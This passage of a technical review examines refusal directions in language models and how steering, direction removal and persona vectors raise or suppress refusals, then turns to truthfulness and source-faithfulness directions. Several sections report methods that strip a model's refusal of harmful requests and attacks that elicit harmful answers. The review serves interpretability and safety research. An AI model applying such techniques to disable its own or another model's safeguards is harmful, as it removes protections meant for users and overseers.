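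Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to explain why different directions all cause refusal. This network rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set, which had 16,384 features for Gemma. Each feature has its own direction. For each kind of refusal, the researchers ranked the features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones.

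Many of the top features recurred across all 11 kinds of refusal. These shared features responded to, for example, requests for harmful content or for knowledge that no model could have. Others appeared in only one or a few kinds and responded to things like harassment, exact predictions of the future or audio to transcribe. On this account, each refusal direction combines the shared features with some specialised ones. Adding any of the directions activates the shared features, which make the model refuse, while the specialised features shape what it says. Steering with the average of just the top ten features for a kind of refusal also raised refusal and over-refusal together, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

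It is unclear how many features all 11 kinds of refusal share. Joad and colleagues report that at the middle layer, 893 features are among the top 1,000 for every kind. But their table of overlaps lists two kinds that share only 767, so at most 767 can be common to all 11. Khindkar and Povarova report that the autoencoder they used for the same model and layer has about 91 features active at a time, so the lower parts of a list of 1,000 probably contain many features that have little to do with refusal. This would also exaggerate the overlap.

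The labels may also be unreliable, because a language model wrote them after reading the prompts that most activate each feature. One feature was labelled "Missing-input/external-content requests" when the prompts came from all the datasets, but "Malware and doxxing requests" when they came only from a set about crimes. The feature may respond to something broader than either label, or to several unrelated things. The evidence that a shared component exists is therefore stronger than the evidence about what it represents.

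### How many directions are enough

Whether refusal needs one direction or several can be tested by adding more and seeing whether control improves. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, turned this idea into a definition. They consider a subspace, meaning all the combinations of k chosen directions, and define steering dimensionality as the smallest k that reliably controls a behaviour. A behaviour has dimensionality t if it meets two conditions:

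- Up to t directions, control improves as the researchers add more.
- Beyond t, further directions bring little or no improvement.

The researchers measure control as the percentage of replies that change in the intended way and are still coherent, both when they add the directions and when they remove them. Without the coherence requirement, a model that produced gibberish would count as having stopped refusing.

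The researchers took activation differences from 200 pairs and extracted one, two, three or five directions using three methods. The first two were principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, which is similar but does not first subtract the average difference. The third sorts the differences into clusters and uses the average of each cluster, so with one cluster it gives the ordinary mean difference. They tested all of these on Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

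In both models, one direction was enough to control refusal of harmful requests, and adding more brought little improvement, which agrees with Arditi and colleagues. The steering dimensionality of safety refusal is therefore one, but several different directions work. All three methods produced a working direction in Qwen, and two did in Llama.

The second behaviour was refusal in what the paper calls general contexts, where the model received an instruction to refuse every request and a question such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Even five directions did not reliably control these refusals. Removing them left the refusals largely in place in Llama. In Qwen, it changed the refusals but also made many replies incoherent. Directions from the safety contrast also did little to suppress these refusals.

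Wang and colleagues infer that refusal in general has a much richer structure than safety refusal. Their experiment does not establish this, because the two sets of directions differ in more than the kind of refusal. The safety directions compare activations on harmful and harmless prompts, taken before the model replies. The general directions compare activations on refusals and helpful answers to the same question, taken at the end of the finished answer. Activations at that point may reflect the text of a refusal without containing what led the model to refuse.

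The tested behaviour also differs. When a model refuses because the prompt instructs it to, suppressing the refusal means making the model disobey. The non-safety refusals that Joad and colleagues studied have other causes, such as a missing file or an ability the model lacks, so a result for one kind of refusal does not establish the same result for the other. The three methods found five-dimensional subspaces that failed, but other subspaces of the same dimension might work.

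### One sufficient direction or the only one

More than one direction can pass both of the tests that Arditi and colleagues used. Suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers, (x, y). A later layer computes the score 0.6x + 0.8y, and the model refuses if the score is above 4. It therefore refuses a harmful request at (3, 4), which scores 5, and answers a harmless one at (1, 1), which scores 1.4.

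Adding 5 units along the first axis moves the harmless request to (6, 1), which scores 4.4, and adding 5 units along the second moves it to (1, 6), which scores 5.4. The model refuses in both cases. Removing the first axis from the harmful request leaves (0, 4), which scores 3.2, and removing the second leaves (3, 0), which scores 1.8. The model answers in both cases. Although the two axes are perpendicular, each one causes refusal when added and prevents it when removed, as does every direction between them. The model still decides by a single direction, (0.6, 0.8), so finding several directions that control refusal does not show that the model has several mechanisms for refusing.

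Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of geometry in real models. They define a concept cone as the set of all vectors

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where b₁ to bₙ are perpendicular unit vectors and none of the weights λ is negative (at least one must be positive). The directions between the two axes in the invented model form a two-dimensional cone. The weights cannot be negative because the opposite of a direction that increases refusal would tend to reduce it.

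The researchers optimised the basis vectors so that every direction in the cone would control refusal, then tested 256 directions sampled from each cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The larger cones were less reliable because more of the sampled directions had only weak effects. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions. The researchers suggest that longer activation vectors leave room for more distinct directions.

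These cones are strong evidence against the idea that only one direction can control refusal. However, as the invented model shows, a cone is compatible with a single underlying decision, so Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether the directions act independently. They found that perpendicular directions can still affect each other. When they removed a refusal direction perpendicular to the mean difference, the activations in later layers also pointed less along the mean difference, and the same happened in reverse. The layers in between had linked the two directions.

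They proposed a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. They searched for directions that came close to meeting it and found several that affected refusal more than random directions did, although each new one tended to have a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of them together suppressed refusal more than removing one. Combining mean differences from different layers gave no such gain, as one would expect if those were versions of the same direction.

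This is the best evidence that a model can reach a safety refusal by more than one route, but it has two weaknesses. The independence condition covers only the directions being compared, so two independent directions could both feed a later decision that lies along a third. The researchers also generated the target replies for the optimisation by steering with the mean difference, so the optimisation searched for other ways to reproduce that direction's effects. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same target replies for every direction may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

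*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* gives a general mathematical reason to expect many working directions. Let o(h) be the scores a model gives to possible next tokens when the activation at some layer is h. For a small steering strength a,

o(h + a·v) ≈ o(h) + a·Jv

where the matrix J describes how each output score responds to a small change in each entry of the activation. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so adding v + v₀ has the same approximate effect as adding v. Multiples of v₀ work equally well, which gives infinitely many vectors that behaviour alone cannot tell apart. The paper argues that such vectors are common in large models. Even where none exists exactly, a v₀ that J shrinks almost to nothing would make nearly as little difference.

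The paper's experiments cover truthfulness and four other traits, but not refusal. Adding a random perpendicular vector to a steering vector changed the trait scores by an average of 0.12 standard deviations in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5 3B. The paper treats vectors as equivalent if their scores differ by less than 0.2 standard deviations. By that standard, two sentiment vectors in Llama are also equivalent, even though their cosine similarity is −0.54. They might score alike simply because neither has much effect, so the experiments are less convincing than the algebra.

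Arditi and colleagues described their work as more of an "existence proof" of a suitable direction than a careful study of how best to find one, and they did not claim to have ruled out alternatives. Their claim that such a direction exists has held up well for refusals of harmful requests. The stronger claim, that this direction is the only one, conflicts with both the cones and the different directions that Wang and colleagues found.

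### One direction can involve every coordinate

García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025) also argue against the single-direction account in *Refusal Steering*, a study of how Qwen models respond to politically sensitive questions about China. They found that the ten largest coordinates of the steering vector for an 80-billion-parameter model held only 1.9% of the total magnitude, and concluded that information about refusal is spread over many dimensions "rather than concentrated in a single direction".

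A single direction can involve any number of coordinates, so a steering vector with many nonzero entries does not imply that refusal depends on more than one direction. For example, the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) has length 1 and four equal coordinates, but it becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) when the axes are rotated so that the first lies along it. Adding multiples of a unit vector v moves every activation h along parallel lines, and projecting v out removes only the component v·h, however many nonzero coordinates v has. A dense vector shows only that the signal is not confined to a few entries of the activation.

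The figure of 1.9% is also about what a random direction would give, if magnitude means the sum of absolute values. Activations in this model have 2,048 entries, and the ten largest entries of a random direction that size would hold about 1.9% of the total. Evidence for more than one direction would have to be of another kind, such as a second direction that improves control beyond the best result from the first alone.

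In the same paper's steering experiments, García-Ferrero and colleagues subtracted a refined version of the mean difference from the 80-billion-parameter model's activations. Refusals of politically sensitive questions fell from 92% to 24%, while refusals of harmful requests stayed at 99%. The two kinds of refusal therefore cannot both depend on this direction.

Steering separated political refusals from refusals of harmful requests much less cleanly in two 4-billion-parameter models. In one, political refusals fell from 89% to 33% and refusals of harmful requests fell from 99% to 55%. In the other, political refusals fell from 81% to 35% and refusals of harmful requests fell from 98% to 78%. The researchers suggest that smaller models represent different kinds of refusal more alike, but the number of steered layers and the steering strength also differed between the models and could also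 explain the result. The method mattered too, since using the plain mean difference reduced the large model's refusals of harmful requests to 81% or 92%, depending on the examples used to build the direction.

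## Harmfulness, refusal and wording as separate properties

The usual contrast between harmful and harmless requests can mix harmfulness, refusal and wording. Two less common cases separate harmfulness from refusal: harmful requests that the model answers, and harmless requests that it refuses, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. The answered harmful requests should score high on a harmfulness direction and low on a refusal direction, while the refused harmless requests should show the reverse.

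### Two positions in the prompt

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses these two cases to compare activations at two positions in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 chat models. The first is the last token of the user's request, and the second is the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's message. The model has processed the full request at both positions, so any difference between them arises while it processes the formatting tokens.

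At each position, the researchers found the centre of the activations for refused harmful requests and the centre for answered harmless ones. They then measured which centre each of the unusual requests was closer to. One version of the score uses cosine similarity:

s(h) = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_answered harmless)

Here h is the activation and each μ is a centre. A positive score means the request looks more like the refused harmful ones.

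At the last token of the request, activations grouped by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the refused harmful ones, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the answered harmless ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, activations grouped instead by whether the model refused. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring positions, but the last token of the request was the only one where answered harmful requests and refused harmless requests both grouped by harmfulness in all the models.

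The grouping has other possible explanations. Zhao and colleagues note that the model may have misjudged the unusual requests. Activations at the end of the prompt would then still reflect harmfulness as the model sees it, and the mistaken judgement would explain the behaviour. Wording could also produce the grouping. If the answered harmful requests are phrased like the refused ones, the two would group together at the end of the request even if the activations there reflected only phrasing.

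The researchers therefore used steering. They computed the harmfulness direction as the mean difference in activations between harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request, and computed the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the two have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. But adding either makes a model refuse harmless requests, so counting refusals cannot show whether the directions represent different things.

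### The reply-inversion test

Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which seeing harm and producing the words of a refusal would lead to different answers. They used the following steps:

1. Put a request into a question about it. For example, the prompt states that the user wants to make a cake and asks, "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.
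2. Record the answer without steering.
3. Steer with the harmfulness direction and record the answer again.
4. Do the same with the refusal direction.

In this task, the model should respond to a harmful request with an agreeable word and to a harmless one with a negative word. A direction that makes the model represent a request as harmful should push it towards "Certainly", while a direction that only makes refusal wording more likely should push it towards "No". The slides by Zhao and colleagues give one example of each kind.

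| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

The cake example alone is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because the answer was already "No" and adding the direction may have had no effect. The bomb example is more informative because adding the direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If the direction represented harmfulness, it should have reinforced "Certainly".

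A reader of the researchers' online summary objected that "No" is not a refusal in this task, because it answers the question instead of declining to answer. If so, the direction did not produce a refusal, which casts doubt on its name. One of the authors replied that the direction is named for its effect of promoting words associated with refusing, and that the form depends on the context. The author expected that, without the instruction to choose between the two words, the model would sometimes decline to answer and sometimes answer with something like "No".

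The objection may be largely right, because the refusal direction could promote a family of negative words without representing a decision to decline. But the two directions still differ, because only the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly" for a harmless request. The harmfulness direction does not simply promote agreeable words either, since it makes models refuse the same kind of request when it is presented in the ordinary way.

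A separate experiment avoids the problem by measuring refusal and judgement on different tasks. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removed the refusal direction from Ai2's open model OLMo-3 7B. The refusal rate fell from 25% to zero, but the score on moral judgements barely changed (0.73 and 0.75). These judgements were about right and wrong, not whether a request was harmful, so the result supports a separation between refusing and judging in general, but not the specific one Zhao and colleagues propose.

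### Detecting harm after refusal fails

If harmfulness and refusal are separate, a model that fails to refuse a request may still represent it as harmful. Zhao and colleagues used this idea to build Latent Guard, which classifies a request by whether its activation is closer to those of known harmful requests or known harmless ones. They tested it on harmful prompts that a model had failed to refuse. On prompts that used persuasion techniques against Qwen2, Latent Guard was correct 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

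Activations can reveal harm in most of these cases (75%), even though the model refused none of them. This figure doesn't measure accuracy on harmful requests in general or include false alarms on harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues also found that training a model to accept harmful requests left the harmfulness signal largely unchanged.

Removing the refusal direction from a model's weights has a similarly small effect on how well probes detect harmful requests. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, trained probes on 12 small models from four families, including versions that other people had modified in this way. The probes' AUROC differed by no more than 0.003 between those versions and the ordinary chat models.

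However, Latent Guard may not work well on new prompt datasets. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, built it from one harmful and one harmless dataset and tested it on others, where it classified many harmful prompts as harmless. This may be because an average based on some kinds of harm misses others. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary more between risk categories than refusal directions do.

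### Separation varies with depth

How distinct the two directions are depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) recomputed both in Llama 3.1 8B from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The directions were most similar around layer 12 of 32, where the researchers call them tightly coupled, and nearly perpendicular by layer 27. The same general pattern appeared in five model families. A steering vector from the middle of the network may therefore mix harmfulness and refusal even if one from a later layer separates them.

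Llorente-Saguer likewise found an average angle of about 73 degrees (a cosine similarity of about 0.3) between a harm direction drawn from all the tokens of a prompt and one read at its last token. Each direction still detected harm well when applied to activations read the other way, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.99. These scores don't establish that both directions represent harm, because the model would also refuse nearly all the harmful requests in ordinary test sets, so a pure refusal direction could score just as well.

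Chua and colleagues also examined attacks that successfully elicited harmful answers. One type left the harmfulness signal high and the refusal signal low, as the account by Zhao and colleagues predicts. A second type raised the refusal signal and lowered the harmfulness signal, and a third lowered both. The second type is hard to reconcile with the idea that activations at the end of the prompt determine whether a model refuses, because the model complied despite a high refusal signal. Refusal may also depend on the harmfulness signal, or on something that neither direction captures.

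### How much of the contrast is wording

Datasets of harmful and harmless prompts can differ even in punctuation. Llorente-Saguer found that requests in AdvBench, a common source of harmful prompts, all end with a full stop, while those in Alpaca, a common source of harmless ones, usually do not. A classifier that checks only the final punctuation mark separates the two sets almost perfectly. Llorente-Saguer therefore removed final punctuation from every prompt.

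This confound matters most at the last token of the request, because one side of the contrast would contain activations for full stops and the other mostly activations for words. Reading at the end of the whole prompt avoids comparing different tokens, but the activation there can still carry information about how the request was written. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) cautiously calls its harmful-minus-benign direction a "refusal-linked" contrast, partly because the benign prompts differ in form.

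In a 2026 forum post, an independent researcher reported testing whether a refusal direction responds to grammatical register, here the difference between a command and a statement. The test used 20 matched sets of four sentences. One set contained a command to write a tutorial on making a bomb, the same command about a candle, and a statement about each object. Within each register, the harmful and neutral sentences had the same structure and differed mainly in subject.

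The researcher scored all 80 sentences along a refusal direction in nine models, ranging from 82 million to 8 billion parameters, and measured how strongly register and content affected the scores. The effect size was partial eta squared:

η² = SS_effect / (SS_effect + SS_error)

SS_effect is the variation associated with one factor, and SS_error is the variation that neither factor nor their interaction explains. The average was 0.638 for register and 0.083 for content. Register had a significant effect in all nine models and content in five. In 77% of the matched comparisons, the neutral sentence scored higher than the harmful one.

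These results do not show that the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues mostly encodes register, because the forum study used a very different direction. The forum study derived its direction from 15 pairs of short phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", and averaged activations over tokens. Arditi and colleagues compared whole requests, read activations after the request, and chose a direction for its effect on refusal. The forum study did not test whether its direction changes a model's behaviour.

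Averaging over all the tokens also dilutes the difference in content much more than the difference in register. Turning a harmful sentence into a neutral one may change only a word or two, while turning a command into a statement changes much of the sentence.

The researcher tried to control for register by building a second direction from 20 pairs of harmful and neutral commands. Register should have cancelled because both sides were commands, but the effect size was still 0.613 for register and only 0.006 for content. This may be because the direction was the first principal component of the harmful-minus-neutral differences. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average difference first, which would discard what the differences have in common, and that is what the direction should capture.

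*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) provides a better-controlled test, using a version of XSTest that matches harmful and harmless prompts on surface features. A probe given only those features had an AUROC of 0.54, close to guessing, while a probe on an internal component of Falcon-Mamba 7B, a model without attention, reached 0.95. Models can therefore represent harm in a linearly readable way beyond those surface features. The test does not show how much an ordinary mean difference, computed from unmatched prompts, reflects wording.

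### Comparing refused and answered harmful requests

Using harmful requests on both sides of the contrast can help keep harmfulness out of a refusal direction. Kwon and colleagues sampled 2,500 examples from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and divided the harmful prompts by whether the unsteered model refused or answered them. Their refusal vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations at the last token of the whole prompt. It should contain less harmfulness than a vector from the usual contrast, but they don't report matching the groups by topic or severity. If the model refuses the most dangerous or explicit requests more often, some harmfulness will remain. Scoring harmless requests that the model refuses against the vector would be a useful check.

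Steering gives some evidence that the vector affects refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B, with a second vector held at constant strength, raising the refusal vector's initial strength from 0.5 to 2.0 increased refusals of harmful prompts from 78.1% to 85.4%. Kwon and colleagues also used the vector in a classifier that decides when to steer. It separated harmful from harmless prompts with 89.5% accuracy in Llama and 92.0% in Qwen2.5 7B. This accuracy does not show whether the vector tracks harmfulness or refusal, because either signal would separate the prompts well.

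For their comparison with Latent Guard, Kwon and colleagues built their own signal from the usual harmful and harmless datasets, rather than from refused and answered harmful requests. Its better performance on new datasets is therefore evidence for their way of scoring prompts, but it doesn't test the new pair design either.

The same method's second vector comes from contrast pairs in which harmfulness and refusal are both roughly constant. The researchers prompted the model to refuse the same harmful requests either briefly or with an explanation and a safe alternative, took the mean difference in activations, and removed the part that overlapped with the refusal vector. On AdvBench, steering Llama with both vectors raised the share of replies that refused and also offered something constructive from 12.9% to 79.0%, while the overall refusal rate hardly changed (93.5% and 92.3%).

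Chua and colleagues compared refusals with harmful answers to the same harmful prompts, subtracting the average activation for the answers from the average for the refusals. Although the prompts were the same, the replies differed in content as well as in whether they refused. The resulting direction was similar to the usual refusal direction in late layers. The method may have caused some of this similarity, because the researchers had obtained the harmful answers by removing the usual refusal direction.

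### How steering and ordinary refusals work

Experiments on a model's components show how a steering vector affects the output. Each attention head calculates scores that determine how much it takes from each earlier token, and what information to copy from those tokens. Steering could change either calculation.

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) tested whether refusal steering changes which tokens attention copies from or what it copies, using Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B. At each generated token, they saved the attention scores from a run without steering, then forced a run with steering to use those scores. This weakened the effect of steering by an average of 8.83 percentage points across tests that induced refusal and tests that suppressed it. Freezing the copied information instead weakened it by 64 points. Refusal steering therefore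 works mainly by changing what attention copies.

Part of this result may come from adding the same vector at every token. This can shift the scores of all earlier tokens by similar amounts, which changes attention little because attention depends only on the differences between scores. The steering vector also has a large effect outside attention, since removing its direct contribution to the feed-forward steps weakened steering by 45 points on average.

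The copied information contains signs of both harmfulness and refusal. For each attention head, Cheng and colleagues calculated what the steering vector adds to the head's output and listed the words this addition most favours. One head in Gemma consistently gave words related to "forbidden", while others gave words such as "malignant" and "subversive". The researchers selected the words they show from longer lists, so these are illustrations rather than measurements. They fit the view that the usual refusal vector mixes harmfulness and refusal.

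Cheng and colleagues also compared the mean difference with two trained steering vectors. The vectors had cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42 with each other, but the connections they acted through in the model overlapped by about 90% or more. Because directions with low cosine similarity can have the same effect through the same components, the reply-inversion test is better evidence that the harmfulness and refusal directions differ than their low cosine similarity is.

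How harmfulness leads to refusal without steering is the subject of a study by Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*. They compared 18 pairs of models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. To measure support for refusal at any point in the network, they converted the activation h into a score z for each possible next token and calculated

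R(h) = log Σ exp(z_refusal) − log Σ exp(z_compliance)

The sums are over words typical of refusals and words typical of compliant answers. The change in R across an attention or feed-forward step measures how much that step adds to the support for refusal. Subtracting the average change for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones shows how much of that contribution is specific to harmful prompts.

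Probes could detect harmful requests before post-training, and post-training did not systematically improve them. But in all 18 pairs, the feed-forward steps added more support for refusal after post-training. The median share of their positive contributions coming from the last quarter of the network rose from 23% to 64%. Post-training in these models therefore seems mainly to connect an existing representation of harm to refusal rather than create one.

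The measure may understate the role of earlier layers because it counts only direct support for words of refusal. An early attention step that causes a later feed-forward step to promote those words scores low. To check for such links, Weng and colleagues changed attention early in the network and then restored the later feed-forward outputs to their original values. This substantially reduced the effect of the attention change on refusal, and the result provides most of the paper's evidence for a connected pathway.

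Reblitz-Richardson also finds that refusal forms largely during post-training. In OLMo-3, a direction from the same request contrast before post-training had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the final refusal direction. In experiments that swapped parts of the activations between requests in 42 matched pairs, refusal depended mainly on a narrow harm signal, while moral judgement used a wider range of moral information. However, Llama 3.1 8B seemed to use broader moral information when refusing.

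### Refusal and the model's persona

Refusal can also depend on a model's persona. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* tests this with a direction for a "compliant" persona. Adding the direction reduced the refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen2.5 7B. However, 56% of the steered Llama replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers, and were typically incoherent or off topic.

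The persona direction's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so it is not simply the refusal direction reversed. The paper concludes that the persona blocks refusal late in the network, after the model has already computed the decision to refuse, because adding the refusal direction early did not restore refusals in Llama, but adding it late restored them to between 43% and 66%.

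Removing the persona direction at the same layer where the researchers had just added it brought Llama's refusal rate back to 96.8%. This is the paper's strongest evidence, but it is less informative than it appears because the removal largely undoes the steering. Removing the direction two layers later is a better test. This restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction at that layer left them at 1.6%. The later layers therefore use the persona component, although the test does not show that they use it to represent a persona.

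The examples used to compute the direction make that interpretation doubtful. One set of instructions tells the model to answer fully and directly, while the other tells it to be evasive, with several of them explicitly telling it to refuse. The "persona" direction may therefore be another kind of refusal direction, based on system prompts instead of harmful requests. Contrasting personas whose instructions never mention answering or refusing would better test whether persona itself controls refusal.

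## Truth, support, correctness and knowing the answer

Researchers use the words factuality, truthfulness and hallucination for directions built from at least five different contrasts:

- True and false statements. A statement is true if it matches the world, like "Lisbon is in Portugal", and false if it does not, like "Lisbon is in Norway".
- Correct and popular wrong answers, as in TruthfulQA. If someone asks what happens to swallowed chewing gum, the correct answer is that it passes through the body, and the popular wrong one is that it stays there for seven years.
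- Supported and unsupported claims. A claim is supported if it follows from a given source, whether or not it is true of the world.
- Replies written under instructions to invent and under instructions to admit gaps. This contrast produces the hallucination persona vector.
- Questions that a model can and cannot answer. The label describes the model, not a statement. A practical test is whether the model gives the right answer reliably, including when researchers reword the question.

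True statements and correct answers can differ in how common they are relative to their false alternatives. "Lisbon is in Portugal" is true and appears more often in training text than the false "Lisbon is in Norway", but the chewing-gum misconception may be more common than the correct answer. A direction that tracked only how familiar a sentence is could separate true from false statements about cities but still score the misconception above the truth.

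### Where the definitions disagree

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) formally defines two of these errors. Here, c is one of the claims that make up an answer, R is a reference source, R ⊨ c means that R supports c, and ¬c is the negation of c.

- The answer is unfaithful if it contains a claim c for which R ⊨ c does not hold.
- The answer is factually wrong if it contains a claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c, or one that is checkable and false.

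A claim can be unsupported without being contradicted. If a source gives a company's revenue but not its number of employees, any claim about the number of employees is unsupported but may still be true. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) similarly distinguishes a factual hallucination, which is a wrong answer, from a grounding violation, which is an answer that the system's documents don't support, whether or not it is right.

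Four cases show how far the contrasts come apart. Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was completed, which was in 1889.

| Case | True? | Supported? | Correct answer? | Invented? | Can the model answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source mistakenly gives 1899, and the model repeats it | No | Yes | No | No | Perhaps |
| The source gives no date, and the model answers 1889 from memory | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
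| There is no source, and a model that does not know the date guesses 1889 | Yes | No source | Yes | Yes | No |
| The model replies "I don't know" | No claim | No claim | No | No | Perhaps |

The formal definition of a factual error works only when the source is correct. A model that corrects the mistaken source's date to 1889 makes a true claim, but the definition counts it as an error because the source supports the claim's negation.

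Accuracy tests count a true answer as a success even when the source does not contain it, so these answers are hard to notice. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* therefore uses questions whose answers are known to be missing from the documents, which makes any answer a grounding violation. Correct guesses are even harder to identify, because a guess can have the same text as an answer from memory.

Refusals can inflate scores on several of these measures. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) points out that a model that declines every question scores 100% for faithfulness. When the researchers told ChatGPT-5-mini not to make things up, it scored highest for faithfulness in the conditions where it failed to retrieve the facts. TruthfulQA also counts a noncommittal reply as truthful, so Li, Patel and colleagues combined truthfulness with informativeness in their steering experiments. A vector that only made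 a model abstain more often would look like an improvement if faithfulness or truthfulness were the only measure.

### Building supported and unsupported claims

One way to build the contrast is to write two continuations of a real document. In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 examples from each of two collections of news articles. They used a language model to write continuations that kept strictly to the article, and others that introduced a plausible detail that the article contradicted or did not support. They then ran each article with its continuation through a separate model and trained a probe on that model's activation at the final full stop.

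The probed model did not write the text, so the probe measures how the model represents a mismatch between two passages it reads, not whether it is aware of inventing something as it writes.

The researchers scored the probe by F1, which combines the share of flagged continuations that are unsupported with the share of unsupported continuations that the probe flags. The probe scored 0.97 on one news collection and 0.99 on the other, and a probe trained on either collection also worked well on the other. But a classifier based on word overlap alone between article and continuation scored only about 0.15 lower, so much of the contrast can be detected without understanding the article.

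*Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) measures the same confound in answers to financial questions. The median share of an answer's word sequences that also occur in the source was 0.545 for faithful answers and 0.338 for hallucinated ones. This overlap separated the two groups much better than length or the presence of numbers, but it varied widely among faithful answers, and low overlap could mean either a paraphrase or a fabrication. A mean difference computed from these answers would contain a component for copying from the source, and steering with it could make a model quote more without making its paraphrases more accurate.

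The two sides of a contrast pair can also differ in specificity and length. A writer asked to insert an unsupported detail tends to add a name, date or number, while one asked to keep to the source has reason to stay general. O'Neill and colleagues kept the unsupported continuations under 40 words, which limits the difference in length but does not remove it.

Swapping one detail for another of the same kind removes more of these cues. If one continuation names James Horner as the composer of a film's score and the other names John Williams, the two have the same structure and nearly the same length. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that methods based on text embeddings, vectors that represent a text's overall content, fail on such swaps. Two answers with the same vocabulary, names and sentence structure have similar embeddings whether or not they are true.

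O'Neill and colleagues built a harder test on the same principle, with 2,000 short stories whose endings either fit the story or logically contradict it. In one contradictory ending, a bald character goes for a haircut. Word overlap scored 0.66 on this test, while the probe scored 0.75, or 0.84 at best with the largest model. A detector that flags every story would score 0.67 if half of the endings are contradictory. The probe therefore detects some contradictions that word overlap misses, but far less reliably than one would expect from the news results.

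Even a perfectly matched swap leaves truth mixed with support, because news articles are mostly accurate. A claim that follows from one is usually true, and an invented detail is usually false. Changing the source instead of the claim would separate truth from support better. For instance, "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889" could appear once after a passage that gives the date and once after a passage that gives only the tower's height. The claim and its truth would then stay the same, although the passages would still differ. Adding false claims with and without a source that supports them would show whether the resulting direction tracks support for false claims as well as true ones.

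### Steering a model toward its source

Many systems search a collection of documents and put the relevant passages in the model's prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model may still answer from what it learned in training. To measure this, researchers create knowledge conflicts by replacing a fact in a passage with a false one, so that the answer shows which source the model used.

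In *ContextFocus*, Anand, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) used 1,501 such examples to build a vector meant to make the model follow the passage. For each example, they contrasted a prompt containing a passage, a question and an instruction to use only the context with a prompt containing only the question. They took the mean difference in activations at the last token of the prompt and added twice that vector at one layer while the model wrote its answer.

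In Llama 3.1 8B, this steering raised the share of replies that gave the passage's answer from 35% to 71% on single-step questions, and reduced the share that gave the original answer from 32% to 9%. On questions that need several steps and involve several false facts, the share giving the passage's answer rose from 12% to 53%. Changing the prompt worked about as well on the single-step questions. When the researchers attributed the passage to a person called Bob and asked for the answer in Bob's opinion, the unsteered model gave the passage's answer 70% of the time. On the harder questions it did so only 30% of the time, compared with 53% for steering.

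These scores reward a model for repeating falsehoods. Given a passage that said the official language of France is Irish, unsteered Llama replied that it is actually French, while the steered model answered that it is Irish. By the table's standard, the steered reply is supported and false. The average reply also shortened from 31 tokens to 16, perhaps partly because the steered model stopped pointing out conflicts. A user might prefer a reply that reports the document's claim and adds that it appears to be wrong, but the scoring counts such a reply as a failure to follow the source.

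The prompts differ in much more than faithfulness, because only one side has a passage and an instruction. Anand and colleagues separated the two. On another test set, the unsteered model gave the passage's answer 55.5% of the time. A vector for the presence of a passage raised this to 67.0%, one for the presence of the instruction to 64.0%, and the combined vector to 75.4%. The researchers conclude that contrasting both together captures faithfulness best. But if s is the instruction, p the passage and q the question, then

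h(s, p, q) − h(q) = [h(s, p, q) − h(p, q)] + [h(p, q) − h(q)]

so the combined vector is exactly the sum of the other two. If the researchers applied all three at the same multiplier, the combined vector may have worked better because it pushed harder. Comparing the vectors at equal length would test this. More strength does not help indefinitely, since multipliers above 2 made the output repetitive and reduced the share of replies that gave the passage's answer.

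### Presence of a passage or choice between sources

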